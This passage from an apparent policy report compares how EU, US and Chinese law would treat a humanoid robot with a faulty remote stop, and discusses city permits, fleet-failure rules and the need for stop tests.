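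The type of space is a practical starting point because a city official can identify it without knowing how the robot works. Used alone, it would put both of the heating company's robots in the simplest category, since they stay inside a private building. The question about infrastructure corrects this. In Finland in 2016, an attack flooded the control systems of two apartment buildings with internet traffic and cut off their heating for about a week in freezing weather. A robot that can close a town's valves could cause similar harm from inside a locked plant.

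Moe and Andrews also see a gap in the rules for large fleets that fail together, and suggest requirements like those for telephone companies, which must have backup power. In the meantime, they advise cities to put conditions in contracts and permits, such as incident reports and disclosure of remote staffing, and to appoint one contact for robot incidents. A city can do this without a new law, but only for robots that need its permission, which the heating company's robot does not.

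### A humanoid without a working remote stop

Suppose a maker sells a humanoid for factory work, and its remote stop does not work. The three systems would respond differently.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | From 20 January 2027, the law requires a remote stop where supervision is relevant, but the maker may check it alone | No general federal rule requires a remote stop | No published mandatory standard for humanoids |
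| When officials find out | They can order a correction, a sales ban or a recall, and impose national penalties | OSHA may cite the factory that uses the robot | They can use general product safety law now, and ban sales if a future mandatory standard requires the stop |
| After an injury | The court presumes a defect if the missing stop breaks a rule meant to prevent that harm | The victim can sue the maker and normally has to prove a defect | The victim can claim from the maker of a defective product |

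The EU imposes the clearest duty, but the words "where relevant" leave some room for argument. A maker could claim that its humanoid needs no remote supervision because it always works beside an operator, though that would be hard to defend if the robot walks around a factory by itself. The Machinery Regulation separately requires an emergency stop on most machines, but a stop button on the robot's back is little use to a supervisor in another room.

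Different rules may apply if the maker sells the same humanoid for housework. The Regulation excludes many household appliances covered by EU law on electrical or radio equipment. If the humanoid counts as one, the remote stop requirement does not apply, although general product safety and liability rules still do. Families would then have less specific protection than factory workers, who at least receive training. In the United States, the consumer agency could seek a recall if it found the robot dangerous enough.

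Under both systems, inspectors would also have trouble deciding what counts as a working stop. A humanoid that falls on someone when the supervisor presses the stop button has responded to the command, but not safely. Inspectors need a published test that specifies how soon a robot that is walking, carrying a load or descending stairs must reach a stable position, and what it must do if the radio link fails. The ISO standard for walking robots is the obvious place for such a test, but it is still a draft.
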